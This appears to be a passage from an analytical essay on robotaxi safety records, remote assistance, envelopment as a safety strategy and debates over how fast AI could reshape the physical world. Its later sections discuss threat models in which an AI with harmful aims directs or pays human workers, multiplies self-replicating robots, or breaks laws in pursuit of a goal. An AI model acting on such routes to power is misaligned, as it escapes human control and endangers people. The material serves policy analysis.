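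Waymo's earlier totals show that a good early record isn't hiding a general decline. eWeek reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over the first 56 million miles. In early 2026, Waymo, the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) and other operators answered questions from Senator Edward Markey, and Waymo's reply gave a reduction of 90% over its first 127 million miles. The reduction is now 95%, and the cars have driven more than half of their total miles since passing 127 million. The latest figure may slightly overstate the reduction, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

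Reimer's point is stronger for particular faults. The school-bus failures began with one software release and involved no collisions, so a crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles would not reveal them. It would also miss the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, because they hit nobody and the comparison excludes freeways. California's DMV could therefore call the freeway service a hazard even though Waymo's figures for city streets were correct.

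The comparison also measures Waymo's cars only where and when the company chooses to run them. If the company keeps cars parked during the worst storms, the human benchmark includes some dangerous hours that Waymo's miles don't. None of the five cities gets much snow. The record is good evidence that the cars handle most of their present domain well, but it provides little evidence of how they would do outside it.

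### A better machine

Some of the growth comes from better driving. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" how often its cars ask for remote help per mile, though it gave no figures. Crash data offer less direct evidence. In Waymo's comparison, the human injury-crash rate ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities. Changing cities seems to affect the cars less than it affects human drivers, though part of the variation in the human figures may come from differences in how often people report crashes.

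Waymo has also moved its software to new vehicles with newer sensors. About 300 of its next-generation Ojai cars were already in commercial service when it opened them to all riders in three markets, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Some launches have also become quicker. Waymo took more than five months in Dallas to go from serving its first public riders to serving anyone with the app, but about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. San Antonio took nearly eight months, so the trend isn't steady.

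A detailed map lets a self-driving car find its lane even when snow covers the lane markings, but someone must first survey each street and then keep the map up to date. The evidence above does not show how much the car could do without its map.

Tesla has long argued for relying much less on such maps. People can drive in a city they have never visited, using their eyes and ordinary navigation directions. A neural network trained on video from a very large fleet might learn to read roads in general, and a new city would then need little or no surveying. A car that relies only on its cameras also has no old map to mislead it when the lanes move. Household robots offer some support, since π0.5 did about as well in new rooms as a version trained in them.

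Driving without a detailed map would be a real gain, because no one would have to make the map first, but the car would still need a structured environment. A car without a detailed map depends more on what its cameras can see at that moment, including clear lane lines and unobstructed signs, and it depends on training data that include enough similar roads.

Tesla's record so far doesn't prove that skipping street surveys speeds expansion. Its March 2026 letter to Markey describes a driverless service in one city, Austin, which began in June 2025. In February 2026, Waymo, which relies on maps, announced that it was opening in four new cities. If surveying streets were the main obstacle to expansion, Tesla should have had the advantage. But it started later, and its driving system may have been less ready.

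In California, Tesla operates its rides under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. A state official said the company "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there, and the permit doesn't require the safety reports that Waymo has to file. A February 2026 Fortune article, which Sataua links to, puts Tesla's robotaxis at four to eight times worse than human drivers. Raw crash counts can make any robotaxi look bad, because operators must report minor contacts that human drivers rarely report. But Tesla has no published comparison on the scale of Waymo's to set against that figure.

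### Preparing the road, mostly in data

Robotaxi companies have changed few physical streets, and the exceptions are mainly places to stop. Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas has set aside zones for driverless cars at two terminals, and the city's Allegiant Stadium has a pickup area for Waymo with its own signs. The cars don't have to look for a gap at a crowded curb. These areas are envelopment in Floridi's sense, but they cover a few hundred feet of a 24-square-mile service area.

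On ordinary streets, a robotaxi company adds mostly information. The largest part is the map, which costs more to make the more streets it covers.

Live data can add changing conditions to the map. Road agencies can publish closures in a common digital format so that software can route cars around them. A connected traffic signal can broadcast its color and the time until it changes, which helps when the car can't see the light clearly.

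A feed of road works makes the car less dependent on recognizing cones, but more dependent on someone entering the closure correctly and on time. The combination can be much better than either alone. Suppose the feed lists 90% of closures, and the car recognizes 99% of the closed lanes it meets. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of closures that both miss is:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

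With the car alone, it would be one in 100. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a crew that sets up in a hurry may put out too few cones and also forget to report the closure. Waymo's Phoenix incidents show that even a planned closure can be missing from the map and go undetected by the car.

A connected traffic signal has a similar weakness. Without backup power, it goes dark and stops broadcasting in a blackout, which is when a car would benefit most from information about the outage.

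Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that, since the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, it has gained the ability to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there then send fewer requests for help because the marking accounts for the dark signals. One person's map entry can replace many separate answers to those requests, but somebody still has to notice the blackout and mark the right area.

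### The people behind the empty seat

Remote assistance covers cases that neither the software nor the map handles well. Suppose a delivery truck has blocked a lane and the only way past is over the center line. The car sends a request for help, and the system assigns it to a staff member trained for that kind of problem. The staff member looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The car checks the path against its sensor data and can reject it or wait, for instance if a cyclist is coming.

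Waymo's cars keep driving themselves during a request for help, and nobody watches them between requests. An answer takes seconds on average. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent replies. The agents can't help a car avoid a collision, because even a fast answer would come too late.

Other companies give their remote staff different powers, according to their replies to Markey.

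| Company | What remote staff do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, but a tool can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph; Waymo had used it only in training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve maneuvers outside the car's usual limits | No |
| Aurora | Give information and advice to trucks | No |
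| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

The newest staffing figure is from February 2026, when Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo kept the rate of requests confidential, and Tesla did not answer that question in its published reply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" across the industry.

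The published figures still put a ceiling on how much remote help Waymo's cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is:

11,760 × 60 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

The true figure must be lower, because agents spend some time waiting and some requests come from cars without passengers. So people aren't secretly driving the cars, but a little help can be essential when a car would otherwise stay stuck. Reimer calls the service "highly automated" rather than autonomous because of the "human components behind the scenes", which seems fair.

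That help ran short during the San Francisco power cut, when 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. The cars coped for the first few hours, but requests for help surged from about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Hoodline wrongly reported this figure as the number of stalled vehicles. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In up to about 60, someone collected the car by hand, though some of these cars were already parked out of the way. Police, firefighters or other emergency staff moved at least two cars.

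A company can keep such a jam from happening again without hiring enough remote staff for the worst day. It can make the cars less likely to request help, as Waymo did by marking blackouts, or it can put fewer cars on the road when the staff are busy. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the availability of its robotaxis if necessary. The number of staff on shift then limits how many cars can operate, however well the cars drive.

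Aurora's rule is stricter. Its trucks must remain safe even if remote staff don't answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. Safety then depends less on the staff, but the delivery still has to wait for someone.

### What a new city costs

Remote staff can cover a new place relatively easily, since an agent in Arizona can help a car in Tampa after learning the local rules. But field crews have to be nearby to tow cars with flat batteries, clean seats, replace broken sensors and collect cars that the police want moved. Waymo says it brings "hundreds of job opportunities" to each city it serves, including mechanics, electricians, security guards and the drivers who test the cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research that reaches a similar conclusion, that robotaxis move work to other roles instead of eliminating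 it.

Better software is the cheapest improvement to extend because every car can receive it, but it still needs testing in each new place. Waymo starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries only its own employees in driverless cars, and then gradually admits the public. A map costs more as the area grows. A depot, chargers and a local crew cost a lot upfront, so the cost per ride depends heavily on how many people use the service.

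Suppose these local costs come to $5 million a year. They add about $2 to each ride in a city that takes 50,000 rides a week, $19 at 5,000 rides a week, and $192 at 500. A small town could manage with a smaller depot, but it would still need at least one tow truck on call. It may therefore go without robotaxis even if its streets are much easier to drive than San Francisco's.

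## Can safety rely on the environment to contain a machine?

A solid barrier can contain a machine whose software has failed. Most of the limits on robotaxis and household robots are weaker, because they depend on the software working or on the owner choosing to keep them. A barrier around a machine also does little to limit an AI system that can act through people.

### Robbins's proposal

Floridi used envelopment to explain where machines succeed. Scott Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses it to judge which machines people should accept. Nobody can say exactly why a modern learning system reached a particular decision, so people often demand explainable systems. Robbins thinks meeting this demand would rule out some of the best uses. A program that detects skin cancer better than dermatologists may do so because it doesn't rely on reasons a person could put into words.

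He would leave the program opaque and keep it inside a small, well-understood environment, either physical or virtual. To build this environment, people need to know five things about the machine. Most of the examples below are his.

| What people need to know | Program that classifies moles | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Photographs of moles, mostly on fair skin | Recorded driving, which may lack some places and weather |
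| Inputs | One picture of a mole | Readings from many sensors, in endless combinations |
| Function | Say whether the mole is malignant | Drive from one place to another |
| Outputs | "Malignant" or "not malignant" | Every turn, swerve, acceleration and stop |
| Boundaries | Pictures of moles | Almost any road, in any weather |

A strict limit on one aspect of a machine's operation can make up for ignorance about the others. Robbins imagines a machine about which people know only that it has rotating blades and swinging hammers. It would still be acceptable if it fought other robots in a protected arena. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is instead safe because it can output only legal moves, even if it receives live video from security cameras all over the world.

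A driverless car can encounter almost anything, and its mistakes can kill. A full envelope would require roads closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, with signs and lane lines that transmit signals, and the cars couldn't leave those roads. Robbins warns that such an envelope could be unfair, for instance to people who can't afford a driverless car. But he concludes that using the machine would be unethical if the envelope is too difficult to build.

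Waymo's safety record on ordinary streets counts against that conclusion, since Robbins's rule would have kept its cars off those streets. He comes close to this objection when he discusses a robot that ranks hospital patients by urgency. He accepts that the robot might do less harm than human staff, but says proving this would be next to impossible, especially before anyone used it. He was partly right, because Waymo could produce the evidence for its cars only by driving them on public streets, so other road users bore the risk before the evidence existed.

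General-purpose robots are a harder problem for the proposal. Robbins accepts that his requirements would exclude a machine meant for any task, but in 2019 he compared discussing the ethics of such machines to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat, pointing out that robots had only just learned to open a door. Companies now train robots to follow instructions in plain language, and Physical Intelligence found it hard to tell which of π0.7's tasks were missing from its training data. If the maker can't list what a robot has learned or what people will ask it to do, safety has to depend more on the boundary.

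### Four questions about a bound

Knowing where a boundary lies doesn't show how well it will hold. Four questions help to test it.

| | Caged factory robot | Rail vehicle | Geofenced robotaxi | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bound hold if the machine fails to notice it? | Yes, if the fence is strong enough | Yes sideways, but the vehicle can run past a signal | No | Walls hold, but nothing separates the robot from people in the room |
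| Does it hold if the operator gains by relaxing it? | Not always: an open gate can save time | Mostly, because new track is slow and expensive | Only if a regulator insists | No, since the owner wants the robot to do more |
| Can outsiders break it? | Only if they get into the factory | Yes, by damaging the track | Partly, by moving barriers or faking signals | Yes, through its data connection or misleading instructions |
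| Can the machine or its owner remove it? | The owner can, with tools | The owner can, over months or years | The owner can, with a software update | The owner can open a door, and so may the robot |

A fence can contain a robot arm even if the robot's sensors fail, but it doesn't protect a worker who walks through the gate. Factories can fit a switch that cuts the power when the gate opens, though a crew under pressure to keep the line moving may be tempted to disable it. Rails similarly keep a train from moving sideways but don't stop it from hitting the train ahead. Many railways therefore add equipment that brakes the train automatically if its driver or computer misses a red signal.

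A geofence has no such backup on the street, because it relies on the car's estimate of its own position.

Operators often have good reasons to relax the limits on where and when a machine operates. Amazon's Proteus is more useful without a fence because it can share a floor with staff, but their safety then depends on its sensors. A robotaxi company can earn more from each street and hour it adds. California's DMV tightened the limits on Waymo by barring its cars from freeways, but only after they had repeatedly entered closed lanes.

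Outsiders can defeat the bound by opening up a place that was supposed to stay closed to the machine, as well as by taking the machine out of its area. By one account, people at the Denver street market had moved the barricades aside for vendors before the Waymo drove in.

Household robots do worst on the last question. A closed door contains a robot vacuum, and stairs contain most wheeled robots, only because those machines lack hands or legs. These barriers depend on the robot's limited abilities, so they won't contain a more capable one. A robot that can open a kitchen cabinet may soon be able to open the front door, and its owner may want it to, so that it can take out the trash.

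The rail vehicle does best overall, largely because track is expensive to move. That expense is also a reason to prefer robotaxis that can use any street.

### The case that costly errors keep AI slow

A wider dispute is whether dependence on the physical world and on human institutions will hold back the influence of AI in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

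Their main reason is that developers can't learn by unlimited trial and error where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions and that driving produced better data. But this took over two decades, because safety concerns limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

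Testing in advance doesn't remove the problem. A program from the company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that power, the ability to change one's environment, is the important quantity, and that people can limit an AI system's power however capable it becomes. A system has to do well in minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or steals, its owner will shut it down long before giving it control of a factory. They would add ordinary engineering controls, such as automatic cutoffs, audits and giving each system only the access it needs.

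The argument's answer to the second of the four questions is that operators usually lose by relaxing a bound. Part of the evidence comes from robotaxis. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the market, while Cruise closed and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think weak safety contributed to both failures. A few companies are too small a sample to establish a rule, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the pattern did not hold for social media, because harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

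Narayanan and Kapoor also make the important assumption that AI systems won't be much more capable than people who use AI, and they leave military AI out of their argument.

### The case that dependence only delays AI

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) assume that AI can already do intellectual work better and more cheaply than people, and ask how soon the physical economy would follow. They call their paper a rough research note and say that people could choose to stop the process.

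At first, AI would have few robots and would direct human workers instead. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch them and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Another doubling would come from office workers who moved to manual jobs after AI took over their old ones. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

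Human workers can only be so efficient, so the next step would be robots that do all physical work, including building more robots and robot factories. After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect very small machines that build things at the scale of atoms. On this view, AI's dependence on the physical world is real but temporary, because people supply the labor until machines can.

Some commenters on the forum LessWrong doubted the first stage described in *The Industrial Explosion*. One expected many office workers to prefer unemployment benefits to manual work. Another asked why an AI would instruct people through a clumsy interface when it could take over existing factories and drones. The estimate also assumes that workers would accept constant monitoring. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people might lose some freedom in exchange for the gain in output.

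### How fast could robots multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for self-replicating robots in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half its physical capital. Factories that made only more factories might therefore double in two years, or in about one if AI managed them better. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it would earn back its price in five months. Including the cost of building new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor lowers it to about one. Their appendix nevertheless ends with "a few years", a slower estimate than the one in the main text.

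They also expect growth to accelerate, because manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of cumulative research spending. If robots followed that pattern, and cheaper robots multiplied proportionally faster, the time for *n* doublings would be:

*T* × (1 − 2^(−*n*/3)) / (1 − 2^(−1/3))

where *T* is the time the first doubling takes. Going from 10,000 humanoid robots to 100 million takes about 13.3 doublings, which gives these results:

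| Assumption | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|
| Doubling every six years, as the world's robots most recently did | 80 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years |
| First doubling in three years, then accelerating | 14 years |
| First doubling in one year, then accelerating | 4.6 years |

These times start only once robots can copy themselves, and much of the disagreement is about when that will be. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will be "self-sufficient", meaning that AI systems and machines could keep increasing their numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

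Yet Lee expects the step from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take only 10 to 20 years, which overlaps with the table, but he doesn't think the prototype exists. Today's humanoids lack the touch and precision of human hands, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week costs more to repair than it is worth. Cotra thinks poor software is the larger obstacle. Expert human operators folded shirts no better than π0.7 did with the same arms, which gives Lee some support, but that was one task on one pair of arms.

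Money may not be the constraint. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports that venture funding for robotics more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, to $40.7 billion a year. Materials and the tasks still left to people may be the constraint instead. One LessWrong commenter cited Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much the whole process can. If robots did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at the old pace, output could rise at most 20-fold.

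Lee expects many such leftovers, in places such as mines and crawl spaces. He also thinks much of what keeps a chip factory running is knowledge nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on that work, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by experiment.

Davidson and Hadshar answer the point about materials by arguing that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes. A commenter objected that for most of history people lived at the limit of the food the land could produce. Neither precedent is strong evidence about an economy that doubles every year.

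### Who decides how much failure is acceptable?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on widespread caution. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy approved prediction software, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

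In that example, a doctor can open the software on a phone and ignore its advice. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, but it doesn't think those barriers will be insurmountable.

It also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so in its view the long wait reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which may improve. This is a good objection to any fixed estimate of how long *learning* must take. Showing that a driver is safe is a separate problem. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the chance that an equally dangerous car would go *m* million miles without one is:

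P(no serious crash) = e^(−0.21*m*)

The chance that a car no safer than a human driver would avoid crashing by luck falls to 5% only after about 14 million miles. Even a car that learned to drive in an afternoon and never crashed would have to drive about that far before its crash record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than people. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could do it in seven weeks. But the company would have to put those cars on the road before it had the proof, and a cautious regulator might not allow that.

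A less cautious government might, particularly in a war. An army can accept a drone that usually fails, and Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete for the military technology that robot factories could produce. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage here, which could let one win the industrial race even after losing the race to build advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's exclusion of military AI therefore matters a great deal for embodied AI, because their account may be right about taxis and hospitals and still not apply to weapons.

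The two camps have since narrowed their differences. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agree that if AI that could do virtually everything people do were in use within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such AI will be in use that soon. They see such general ability as a joint property of a system and its environment, so a laboratory couldn't produce it without a long period of real-world feedback.

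### Does an AI need a body of its own?

Robbins gives an example of harm caused by a machine that can't move. In 2018, an Amazon Echo speaker mistook parts of a couple's private conversation for commands and sent a recording of it to one of the husband's employees. The walls of the house didn't prevent this, which is why Robbins counts a machine's access to data and contacts as part of its boundary.

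A more capable AI system with worse aims could do physical work by directing people. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras on their heads and get the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could fill the gaps among millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered around the world. Lee also hopes that people wouldn't put up with this arrangement.

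How long physical dependence would protect people depends on what the AI is trying to do. Lee's 50 years might be about right for an AI that had to sustain itself without people, since it would need mines, power stations and chip factories. But an AI would need much less to cause serious harm while people kept those things running. Many of the necessary machines already exist. Another LessWrong commenter observed that the world has plenty of cars and drones but lacks AI good enough to operate them.

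Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI with money could pay people to do ordinary jobs. Its need for human labor would then limit it only if the workers saw a reason to refuse, and they might not see one.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty with phishing. Finding an employee's public posts and writing a persuasive email can both be innocent, so a model asked to do one of them can't detect that it is helping an attack. Someone hired to collect a parcel or assemble a part may not be able to tell either. Narayanan and Kapoor propose putting the main defenses against misuse where the harm would occur, and they apply the same approach to AI systems with harmful aims of their own. For example, suppliers could screen orders for materials used in biological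 weapons, and that check can work whether the customer is a person, an AI or someone an AI has hired.
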